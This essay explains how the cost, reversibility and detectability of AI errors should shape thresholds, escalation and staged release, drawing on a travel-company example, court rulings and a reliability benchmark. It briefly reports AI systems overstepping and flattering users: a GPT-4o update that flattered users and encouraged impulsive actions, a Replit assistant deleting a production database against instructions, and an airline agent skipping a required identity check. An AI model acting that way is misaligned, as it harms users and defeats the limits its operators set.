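# How the cost of errors decides where AI failures show, and how to stage deployment accordingly

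## Error costs, abstention and staged release: the background

The cost of an AI system's error depends on where the output goes. Suppose a language model, a program that generates text, writes this sentence for an airline: "You can claim the discount after your trip." If the airline gives the discount only to passengers who ask before they fly, the sentence is false wherever it appears.

In one use, the model puts the sentence into a draft for a marketing page. A copywriter who knows the fare rules deletes it in perhaps a minute. No passenger reads it, and most likely nobody records the error. In another use, the model sends the sentence to a passenger who has asked about the discount in a chat window. The passenger buys a full-price ticket, flies, files the claim and learns that the airline will not pay. An organization that wants to use such a model therefore has to decide, for each task,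 when the system may act alone and when it should hand over to a person. It also has to decide who should use the system first.

A dispute much like the passenger's reached British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline then declined to refund the difference. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered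 the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada never explained to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the software may have been something simpler than a language model, but the airline would have owed the same amount either way.

A copywriter expects mistakes in a draft and has the fare rules to hand. A passenger has neither advantage, and the payments news site PYMNTS noted in *Courts to Companies* (2026) that an invented policy looks real when it comes through the company's own support channel. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools as well as write text. A person who reviews an agent's output before it takes effect can catch its failures, but when the output is the final action, every failure takes effect. An agent that is useful as an assistant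 may therefore be unacceptable when it acts without review.

The airline's model misbehaved in both uses. *Misbehavior* means any output or action that breaks the task's requirements, from a false statement to an unauthorized action, whether or not anyone notices it. The word does not imply intent. It also covers actions that turn out well. For example, if company policy requires a manager's approval for large refunds, a system that pays the correct amount without asking has misbehaved. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists such unauthorized actions separately from erroneous ones, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date.

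### Four tasks

An invented travel company is considering a language model for four tasks. Any prices given for its errors are illustrative.

| Task | Example of misbehavior | When it takes effect | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an advert | The draft promises a free upgrade that does not exist | Only if the copywriter lets it through | Yes, by deleting a line |
| Issuing a refund | The system pays back a fare that the rules make nonrefundable | When the money leaves the account | Sometimes, if the customer cooperates |
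| Making a booking | The system reserves June 12 instead of July 12 | At confirmation | Cheaply at first, later at the price of a new ticket |
| Agreeing a legal term | The system accepts a clause that lets a hotel cancel without notice | When the company accepts the contract | Only with the hotel's consent |

Much of the difference between the tasks is in the last column. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine the impact of an agent's errors, and says contracts and sales, for example, are hard to reverse because they create further obligations. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists canceling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments as actions that need human oversight until people trust the system more.

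An error in the advert does little harm because a copywriter reviews the draft before the public sees it. If the company lets the model publish directly, the false upgrade becomes a promise to every reader, and the harm from an error comes much closer to that in the other three tasks.

### Four quantities that people confuse

When people ask whether a model is good enough for a task, they often conflate how often it is wrong, how much harm a wrong output does, how likely anyone is to notice, and who bears the harm. The Air Canada case shows how weakly these can be related.

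The ruling doesn't show how often the chatbot was wrong. It may have given the same answer to one grieving passenger or to thousands. An accuracy test could measure the error rate, but a misspelled slogan and a wrongly accepted contract clause would each count as one error.

The *error cost* of a wrong output is the total loss when the output takes effect, including repair, compensation and lost trust. The tribunal put the damages at $650.88 and added interest and its own fees. That total is the minimum error cost, since the airline's staff also spent months on correspondence and had to prepare a defense, and the chatbot's mistake became public. Engineers in fields such as aviation have long treated the frequency and severity of failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues do the same for AI agents, with one measure for how often an agent breaks its constraints and another for how severe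 the violations are. IMDA likewise defines risk by likelihood and impact.

Neither pair includes the chance that somebody notices the error. Moffatt first applied for the refund on November 17, 2022, and on February 5, 2023 sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The correction began with a customer who had lost money, kept the evidence and persisted. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and told eligible passengers that no discount existed, many would have paid the full fare and never complained.

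Moffatt bore the loss for about fifteen months, until the ruling shifted most of it to the airline. The company does not always end up bearing the loss. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good, which left the customer disappointed. A company that counts only its own losses will see little cost in such an error and have little reason to look for more like it.

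The four can vary independently. A model that drafts adverts may make mistakes every day, but they cost little and someone is assigned to check for them. The same model may accept a bad clause in a hotel contract once a year, and the company may find out only when the hotel invokes it.

### Abstention, escalation, confidence and calibration

An AI system *abstains* when it declines to answer or act. Abstaining can be better than making an error, just as a visitor asking for directions would rather hear "I'm not from here" than be sent the wrong way. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models, describes a spectrum from outright refusal to replies that decline and then guess anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, counts "I don't know", "I can't say" and replies that point out a problem in the question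 as abstentions. Hedged replies can be useful because readers are free to discount them, but hedging does not work for actions, because a refund or booking takes effect even if the system attaches a disclaimer.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces abstention to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline. Some cases are ambiguous given the available information, as when a customer asks to move "the Friday flight" but has tickets for two flights that day. Others are too unlike the training data, such as a question about a fare type the company introduced last week.

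A cashier who isn't allowed to accept a return without a receipt calls the manager. This is an example of *escalation*, which means abstaining and passing the case to a person. Escalation settles cases that just saying "I don't know" would leave open, but it takes up somebody's time. The *review cost* is the cost of having a person handle or check one case. OpenAI's guide recommends escalating when the system fails repeatedly, such as when it still cannot tell what a customer wants after several attempts, or when an action is high-risk.

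From the start of 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will require companies with revenue above $500 million to put a customer through to a human within 15 minutes or schedule a return call, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). These companies will need staff to take the handovers however good their chatbots are. Fines run up to $5,000 per violation.

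A model's *confidence* is its stated or computed probability that an output is right, like the number in "I'm ninety percent sure the shop closes at six". Rabanser and colleagues, for example, ask an agent to rate its own confidence after it finishes a task. This number is separate from the tone of the text. A model can write "You can claim the discount after your trip" in the same assured tone whether it has found the rule or invented it.

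An AI system's stated confidence is believable if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the actual share of correct answers. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster also needs *discrimination*, which for an AI system means how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

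With a usable score, the travel company can let its system act when confidence is high and escalate otherwise. The *threshold* is the probability of being right below which the system should escalate. It depends on the error cost and the review cost, so the system can act with less certainty on a slogan than on a contract clause.

### The usual sequence of release

Organizations seldom release a new system to everybody at once. They commonly start with offline tests on prepared cases, with no customers involved, then move to use by staff, limited use by outsiders and finally general use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version of this process for ChatGPT, which starts with evaluation datasets, hands-on sessions with internal experts and safety evaluations, followed by a comparison test on a small number of users and then the full rollout.

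The main boundary in this sequence is between the *internal stage*, in which an organization's staff use the system before customers or the public do, and the *external stage*, in which outputs reach customers, the public or other outside parties. Teams have good reason to start internally, because outputs stay within the organization, where people can step in and errors usually do less harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) confirmed this in interviews.

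IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, followed this order with AI coding assistants. From October 2025, only GovTech employees could use them, only on systems that were not critical infrastructure, and without connections to external tool servers. A second phase extends access to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. GovTech limited the users, the tools and the systems together, but each is a separate choice. If only employees can use an assistant but it has permission to change the live booking database, it can still do expensive damage during the internal stage.

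Deploying a system first where errors do little harm limits the damage while people learn about it. It is less clear whether this stage reveals the failures that will matter later, when errors do more harm. There is some reason to expect that it will, because both stages use the same model, so a gap in its knowledge of the fare rules will be present in both. But a copywriter who deletes a false sentence may tell nobody, and staff do not ask the questions that a bereaved passenger asks.

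A failure can also pass through every stage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small test had seemed to like the new version. Some internal testers had said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI relied on the favorable results and gave the testers' warning too little weight. It began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout. Rabanser and colleagues list other systems that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in deployment, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice and a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions.

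The travel company's copywriters have used the model for three months and have found nothing worse than clumsy slogans. Somebody now proposes letting it issue refunds, and the company has to decide how much weight to give those three months.

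## Put a price on each kind of error

From three months of advert drafts, the travel company has some idea of how often the model makes mistakes. To judge the refund proposal, the company also needs to know what a wrong refund decision would cost. The system could err in at least two ways, by paying a customer who is not owed a refund or by refusing one who is.

Decision theorists record such prices in a *cost matrix*. It has a row for each action the system can take and a column for each way the facts may turn out. Each cell holds the cost of taking that action if those are the facts. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out how to build such a table and how to make decisions with it. One for the refund desk might look like this, with illustrative figures:

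| Action | Customer has a right to the refund | Customer has no right to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $30 |
| Refuse | $70 | $0 |
| Pass to an employee | $4 | $4 |

The $30 is what the company loses on a typical wrong payment after some customers have sent the money back. The $70 covers the complaint, a goodwill payment and the business lost when customers leave. The last row assumes the employee always decides correctly.

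The system should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its column. Suppose a customer's fare conditions are ambiguous and the system estimates a 60 percent chance that the customer has no right to a refund. Paying has an expected cost of $18 (60 percent of $30), and refusing has an expected cost of $28 (40 percent of $70). Escalating the case costs $4, so the system should do that.

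The system should pay at three in the morning, when no employee is on duty, even though the customer probably has no right to the money. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it the full amount.

The probability has to be specific to the case. A model that decides 95 percent of refunds correctly may be close to guessing on this one. On a clear case, with a 98 percent chance that the customer has no right to the money, refusing has an expected cost of only $1.40, so it is no longer worth spending $4 to escalate to an employee. A later section covers the exact confidence at which the system should stop escalating.

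The company pays for an excessive refund, but a wrongly refused customer bears the loss and may give up. Suppose the company counts only losses in its own accounts and enters $0 for a wrong refusal. Refusing then costs nothing whatever the facts are, so a system that applies the rule correctly to those costs will refuse everybody. Elkan calls this dominance. If one action never costs more than another, no evidence about a particular case can make the other action cheaper.

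Each cell in the table gives the extra cost compared with the correct action. These figures are enough for choosing an action but not for budgeting, since a correctly paid refund appears as $0 although the fare leaves the account. Elkan criticized a cost matrix for German bank loans on these grounds. The matrix put the cost of a loan that the customer fails to repay at 5, of turning away a good customer at 1 (the forgone profit), and of either correct decision at 0. If the bank lends to one good and one bad applicant and turns away one of each, it earns 1 and loses 5, so it is down 4. Four good loans would have put it up 4, a difference of 8, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. The bank would still lend to the same people, because both methods favor lending when repayment is more than five times as likely as default. But its totals would be wrong, so Elkan recommends measuring every gain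 and loss from the position before the decision.

### What goes into the price

Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's note on booking errors, describes a traveler who asks for an oceanfront hotel in Naples. The system reserves a nonrefundable room in Naples, Florida, though the traveler is flying to Rome. Besides the price of the room, the firm counts replacement lodging, ground transport, change fees and incidental expenses as losses. If a last-minute replacement room costs three times as much as the first, the traveler is still out of pocket by twice the original price after a full refund.

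If someone had spotted the wrong Naples within the hour, the hotel might have canceled the booking without charge. Whether an error can be reversed often depends on how soon someone discovers it, because most ways of undoing an error expire. Hotels have cancellation deadlines, and American cardholders have to report a billing error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

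Compensation is usually the easiest part of an error's cost to estimate. In Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal calculated that his two flights would have cost C$979.48 at bereavement rates and awarded him the difference between that and what he had paid. No one bills a company for lost trust, but the company can estimate it by comparing how often customers come back after an error with how often similar customers come back without one. A new service will have few such customers to compare.

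The cost of an error also depends on how often it is repeated. An employee who misremembers a fare rule misleads the customers on one shift, but a chatbot that has the rule wrong may give the same answer to everyone who asks until somebody corrects it. Eighty-nine days after Moffatt relied on its chatbot's answer, Air Canada conceded that the wording was misleading. If ten passengers a day had relied on the same answer during that time and each had lost as much as he did, the damages would have come to about C$580,000.

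Errors that share one cause are also easier to miss in a short trial than scattered errors, even when the average loss is the same. Suppose two refund systems each handle 1,000 requests a month, and each error costs $40. The first makes unrelated errors in 5 percent of cases, so it loses about $2,000 every month. The second makes no errors in nineteen months out of twenty, but in the remaining month it misreads a new fare rule, gets all 1,000 cases wrong and loses $40,000. Both lose an average of $2,000 a month. But if the bad months come at random, the second system has an 86 percent chance of getting through any three months without an error, and a company that saw only those months would think it was the better system.

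It therefore helps to estimate the cost of each cause of error as well as the cost of a single error. The cost of a cause is the cost of one error multiplied by the number of cases the cause affects before someone stops it. A mistake that only one customer's odd itinerary can trigger affects one case, while a wrong line in the policy document the system consults may affect every customer who asks.

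### Illustrative prices for the four tasks

The company settles on the following illustrative prices and assumes that the model is right 95 percent of the time at every task.

| Task | Error cost | Review cost | Average loss per unreviewed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an advert | $5 | $4 | $0.25 |
| Issuing a refund | $40 | $4 | $2 |
| Making a booking | $100 | $4 | $5 |
| Agreeing a legal term | $20,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

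The last column is 5 percent of the error cost. The $40 for refunds is the average cost of an error, assuming three in four are wrong payments at $30 each and the fourth is a wrong refusal at $70. The $5 for an advert covers only an internal draft.

At the same accuracy, an unreviewed legal term costs 4,000 times as much on average as an unreviewed draft. If the reviewer catches every error, checking a draft would cost $4 and save an average of $0.25, while checking a refund would cost $4 and save $2. After the cost of the check, the average saving would be $1 per booking and $900 per legal term.

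The $1,000 cost per contract is an average. Out of a hundred contracts, about ninety-five cost nothing and five cost $20,000 each. A company that signs twenty a year without review has a 64 percent chance each year of accepting at least one bad clause.

### Courts can move the cost

The law largely determines how the parties split the cost of an error, and two rulings show how a company can have to pay for what its system wrote.

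Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

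The decision carries limited weight as law. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a mailing list of lawyers, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also tried to rely on terms in its tariff but never produced the text, so the tribunal did not have to decide the important question of whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline.

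In Germany, an AI error harmed people who were not customers. Two Munich publishers found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary above the search results, which began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summary had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

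Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), decided the case on May 28. Earlier German rulings had limited the liability of search engines because they only help people find what others have written. The court held that an overview is different because it contains Google's own statements, which Google can check against the pages it draws on. Google argued that users can follow the links and check for themselves. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and compared the overview's readers to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German law did not require the publishers to prove carelessness. The court considered whether Google had to check only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had still not checked.

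The publishers won an injunction, an order to stop, but no damages. Until then, they had borne the harm to their reputation. Now Google could be fined up to €250,000 for a repeat. Google pointed out that its search no longer showed the disputed texts, but the court held that the risk of repetition remained because nobody could rule out the algorithms generating the same claims again. Google had also declined to give a binding promise backed by a penalty.

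The injunction may not stand. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and So reported that it would appeal (*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). The outcome matters because Google produces so many AI Overviews. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi that found 91 percent of them correct, which at Google's scale still leaves millions of wrong answers an hour. Most of those errors harm nobody's reputation, so the accuracy figure gives little idea of what they cost.

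### When the customer's own agent makes the mistake

Air Canada and Google answered for errors made by systems they ran themselves. It is less clear who pays when a traveler's own AI agent books the wrong date on a travel company's website.

In the United States, the answer depends partly on how the traveler pays. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the position between consumers and their banks as largely settled. For debit cards and bank transfers, the law presumes that consumers who hand over credentials have authorized the payments, even if the agent goes beyond its instructions. Credit card rules also treat a payment as authorized when the agent only appears to have authority, but they let consumers dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant then bears the loss, so the travel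 company could pay for an error by an agent it neither built nor chose.

Others see more doubt. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks must pay under the debit rules. CBA, a trade association of American consumer banks, says it is uncertain how existing protections apply to agents' payments. Chargeflow, a company that sells help with payment disputes, notes in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that the official commentary on the debit rules covers a consumer who lends a card to a relative or a coworker, but nobody has settled whether software counts as such a person. Goodwin's reading is plausible, but it depends on an analogy that regulators have not yet endorsed.

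Goodwin agrees that the matter is open between the traveler and the agent's provider. The firm imagines an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler can argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider can argue that nobody mentioned this condition. The outcome would depend on what the traveler asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

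New and proposed rules differ in how they treat consumers who use agents. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make cardholders responsible for whatever an agent provider does, but add no procedure for disputes. On November 11 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, under which consumers could choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases, or none. They would keep their consumer rights when using an agent. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where agents are involved. Britain's Treasury closed a consultation on payments by agents in October and had not responded by mid-November.

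The travel company does not yet know what share of such a loss it would have to pay. It can still estimate the whole loss, because a replacement flight costs the same whoever pays for it.

### Contracts that cap or shift the loss

Companies can set the division in their terms instead of leaving it to the courts. According to Morgan Lewis, the terms of travel services often disclaim the accuracy of other companies' information, make the traveler responsible for checking the confirmation, and limit liability to what the traveler paid for the service. How far this works depends on local law and on the company's advertising. A company that sells a hands-free booking assistant will struggle to argue that customers should have checked every detail. Morgan Lewis also suggests asking the customer to confirm the destination, dates, price and cancellation terms before a nonrefundable booking, which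 makes some errors less likely instead of only changing who pays for them.

Besides the customer's contract, there are contracts between the company, its AI supplier and the hotels. Bargaining power strongly affects who bears the risk under these contracts. Goodwin expects large merchants to push the risk of disputed purchases onto the agent platforms, but doubts that small merchants can.

A liability cap also leaves the customer with a larger share of the loss when errors repeat. Suppose the AI supplier's liability to the travel company is capped at $12,000 a year. If one bad hotel clause costs $20,000, the company recovers at most $12,000 and bears at least $8,000. If the model accepts the same clause in ten contracts that year, the loss is $200,000 and the company still recovers at most $12,000.

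So the company should price the total loss before working out its own share. If it starts with its share, a favorable contract will make a dangerous task look safe, even though the contract doesn't reduce what customers and hotels lose.

### Losses too rare to price

A serious objection to this method is that rare errors are hard to price. The company can learn the price of a wrong refund from a few hundred refunds, but it may see one ruinous contract clause in ten years, or none. Its $20,000 figure for the clause is therefore little better than a guess, and using it in a calculation makes it look more precise than it is.

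The objection is right about the evidence. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, describes joint work with Bianca Zadrozny in which neither the cost nor the probability is known for a new case, so both need estimating. Even if no bad clause has turned up in 200 contracts a model has agreed, its true error rate could still be about 1.5 percent. At $20,000 an error, that is an average loss of $300 a contract, three times the lawyer's fee. Some of the 200 may also contain a bad clause that no hotel has invoked yet.

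But a price range is often enough for the company to choose between actions. Suppose a bad clause costs somewhere between $5,000 and $200,000. With a 5 percent error rate, the average loss per contract is between $250 and $10,000. A lawyer's check costs $100, so it is worth having even at the low end.

A sensitivity check measures how far a figure would have to move to change the decision. The error cost would have to fall from $20,000 to below $2,000 for legal terms, but only from $100 to below $80 for bookings. A small improvement in the model would also change the decision for bookings, because at 97 percent accuracy the average loss on an unreviewed booking drops to $3, which is less than the $4 check. The company should therefore focus on estimating the cost of a wrong booking, which it can collect data on, and worry less about the exact cost of a bad clause.

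A cost range doesn't help when nobody can defend an upper limit. A clause that makes the company liable for every loss a hotel might suffer could bankrupt the company, and the average cost over many contracts means little if one of them can do that. It is better to prohibit the system from ever accepting such a clause, however confident it is, which means deleting the row from the cost matrix. The same goes for actions that are illegal or that the company has promised never to take.

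The prohibition may fail whether it is a written instruction or a technical control. The terms for Visa's business payment controls, for example, exclude liability if the controls fail to block a transaction that the customer's rules should have stopped. It is safer to give the system no authority to sign at all.

A prohibition implies a price for an error even if nobody states one. Suppose a later model accepts only one bad clause in 10,000 contracts, and the company still pays a lawyer $100 to review each contract. It is spending $1 million to prevent one error. That may be sensible if the error could close the business. But if the most the company could lose is $20,000, the reviews waste money, and it should revisit the rule when the model improves.

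## Predict which failures will be noticed

The travel company's copywriters have reported nothing worse than clumsy slogans in three months. The model may rarely make serious errors. But the copywriters may also have read its drafts carelessly, or found false claims and deleted them without telling anyone. A simple formula keeps these explanations apart:

failures seen = cases × error rate × chance that someone checks × chance that the finder reports it

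A check here means looking closely enough to find the error. The chance of a check and the chance of a report both apply only to wrong outputs. A company may audit 2 percent of its bookings, but a traveler whose ticket shows the wrong date will probably notice, so the chance of a check on a wrong booking is far above 2 percent. A report has to reach somebody responsible for the system, so a copywriter's complaint to a coworker doesn't count.

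Suppose the model handles 2,000 cases of each task and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Three in four refund errors are wrong payments, the same share used in the earlier prices. The checking and reporting rates are illustrative.

| Task | Errors | Chance that someone checks | Chance that the finder reports it | Failures seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an advert | 100 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Issuing a refund: customer wrongly refused | 25 | 80% | 50% | 10 |
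| Issuing a refund: customer wrongly paid | 75 | 40% | 10% | 3 |
| Making a booking | 100 | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| Agreeing a legal term (first year) | 100 | 10% | 80% | 8 |

A manager who saw only the last column would think the model was eight times as bad at bookings as at adverts, although its error rate is the same for both.

The copywriters find almost every error, but deleting a false line is quicker than reporting it. If they reviewed 200 drafts in the three months, about ten contained an error. At the rates in the table, there is a 41 percent chance that nobody reported any of them.

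The refund reports are misleading in a more harmful way. Three-quarters of the errors are overpayments, yet ten of the thirteen reports come from customers the system refused. A customer who expected $200 and got nothing will often complain, while one who got $30 too much may not notice and has little reason to mention it. If the company treats the reports as a fair sample of the errors, it will conclude that the system is too strict and make it more generous, which will increase overpayments.

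The low number of cases also matters for legal terms. The company signs about twenty contracts a year, so it would take a century to reach 2,000. It should expect one bad clause in the first year, and it has about an 8 percent chance of hearing about it that year.

### Who has a reason to look

Expensive errors are often likely to be noticed because the person who bears the loss has a reason to investigate. A traveler who cannot board a plane will go back to the confirmation email and then call the company. Jake Moffatt kept a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer because he wanted his money back. In the table, a wrong booking costs more than a bad advert and produces many more reports, but the legal term costs far more than either and produces the fewest reports.

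Some failures go unnoticed because their effects are delayed. A clause that lets a hotel cancel without notice has no effect until the hotel wants to cancel. If there is a 10 percent chance of that each year, 41 percent of such clauses will be noticed within five years, but fewer than 3 percent during a three-month trial. By the time the hotel cancels, the company may have replaced the model, and nobody may connect the dispute with the old one.

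Failures are also harder to notice when they harm nobody. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must verify every caller's identity. A caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent skips the check and changes the booking correctly. The caller is the account holder, so nobody complains. But the agent still broke the rule, and an impostor who guesses a booking reference could get through the same way.

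An error is more likely to be reported if it is repeated. Only 4 percent of overpayments in the table lead to a report. But if the system misreads one fare rule and overpays fifty customers, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them tells the company, provided they decide independently. Whoever takes that call has to look for the cause. An employee who thanks the customer, takes back the $30 and closes the case leaves the other forty-nine errors in place.

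### Staff who expect blame report less

In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson tested whether well-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. Across eight units, detected error rates were instead higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

The pattern remained when Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness, so it doesn't seem to be the result of hospitals sending sicker patients to the best units. She proposed that the detected error rate depends on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them. She thought willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

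Nurses' comments about their managers support this. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who was "made to feel like a two-year-old" after a mistake. Managers of the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* describes two units that rarely reported errors, where nurses expected that "heads will roll". Edmondson concluded that her study would not have uncovered every error in those units.

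Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each one really made, so the study cannot establish that the better-led units were safer. But it gives a strong reason to doubt any ranking of teams by the errors they report.

The effect can reverse such a ranking. Suppose two offices use AI systems to issue refunds. In the first, the system makes 100 errors and staff report 60 percent of them. In the second, it makes 300, but staff report only 10 percent because the manager blames whoever handled the case. Head office sees 60 reports from the first office and 30 from the second, and may tell the first to learn from the second.

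AI gives staff some new reasons not to report errors. An employee who approved a wrong refund without reading it has to admit that to report the model's error. If managers have told everyone to use the model as much as possible, reporting its failures may look like resistance. An organization can reduce the first problem by promising not to punish people for errors they report themselves. It should then expect more reports, and not take the increase as evidence that the model has become worse.

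### A test that examines every run

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, avoid much of this problem because researchers can examine every output, whether or not anyone would have complained. The study by Rabanser and colleagues is especially useful to the travel company because half of it concerns airline customer service.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated airline customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. The team used only the 26 verified airline tasks out of 50, because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

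Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the models' random variation to zero where the settings allowed it. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools that failed 20 percent of the time.

The repeated runs measure *consistency*, or whether an agent does equally well each time it attempts the same task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all 15 models.

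Inconsistent errors are hard to confirm. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a certain refund in two runs out of five. When the customer complains, an employee enters the same request to check. The agent now has a 60 percent chance of approving it. If it does, the employee may conclude that the customer misunderstood.

For τ-bench, the researchers also checked whether the agent followed four rules. It had to avoid unauthorized changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify identity, and not let customers talk it out of the airline's policy. A language model judged this by reading the whole conversation as well as the outcome, so it could catch a skipped identity check that did no harm.

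Rabanser and colleagues measure how often agents break rules by the share of tasks with at least one violation. They measure severity separately, giving the worst violation in each of those tasks a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and averaging the weights. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a measure of risk, but it can hide important differences between agents. An agent that breaks a rule mildly in 20 percent of tasks and one that breaks a rule severely in 5 percent both score 0.05. The researchers also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare disaster.

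Their weights are better suited to comparing models than to making decisions about one company's tasks. A severe violation counts four times as much as a mild one, but in the travel company's illustrative prices, a bad contract clause costs 4,000 times as much as a bad advert. The company should therefore use its own prices.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. This matters for the proposal to let the model issue refunds, especially because customers seldom report errors in their favor. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

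Other kinds of reliability improved less. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even as accuracy increased. Stated confidence became better calibrated. It also generally became more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It used a language model to judge conversations, and such a model can miss violations or flag ones that did not happen. The two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, and the researchers tried only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. Setting random variation to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

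The airline test is also small, with five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 conversations, per model. If a model commits a severe violation once in 1,000 conversations, there is an 88 percent chance that it won't appear in 130 independent conversations.

### Court filings and office drafts

Lawyers who rely on AI sometimes file briefs that cite cases that do not exist. These are among the AI errors most likely to be noticed, because the opposing lawyer wants to discredit the brief, can look up a citation in minutes and can tell the judge at once. Judges also have reasons to care. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a January ruling in which Linda Kevins, a New York judge, warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and can harm the reputations of judges falsely credited with the invented opinions.

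The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and it does not try to count all the fake citations in court filings. As the programmer Willison (2025) stressed about an earlier version, it records lawyers whom courts have caught.

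Charlotin counted 1,352 cases in the database in April, so it grew by more than 60 percent in about six months. Lawyers may have filed more invented citations, but opponents may also have become more suspicious, and volunteers may have sent more decisions to the database. The totals don't separate these causes. They also don't show that American lawyers are more careless than others, because nobody knows how many filings in each country used AI.

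Lawyers probably catch many more errors before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they retrieve documents before answering. If a lawyer checks the answer and removes a false citation, the opponent never sees it.

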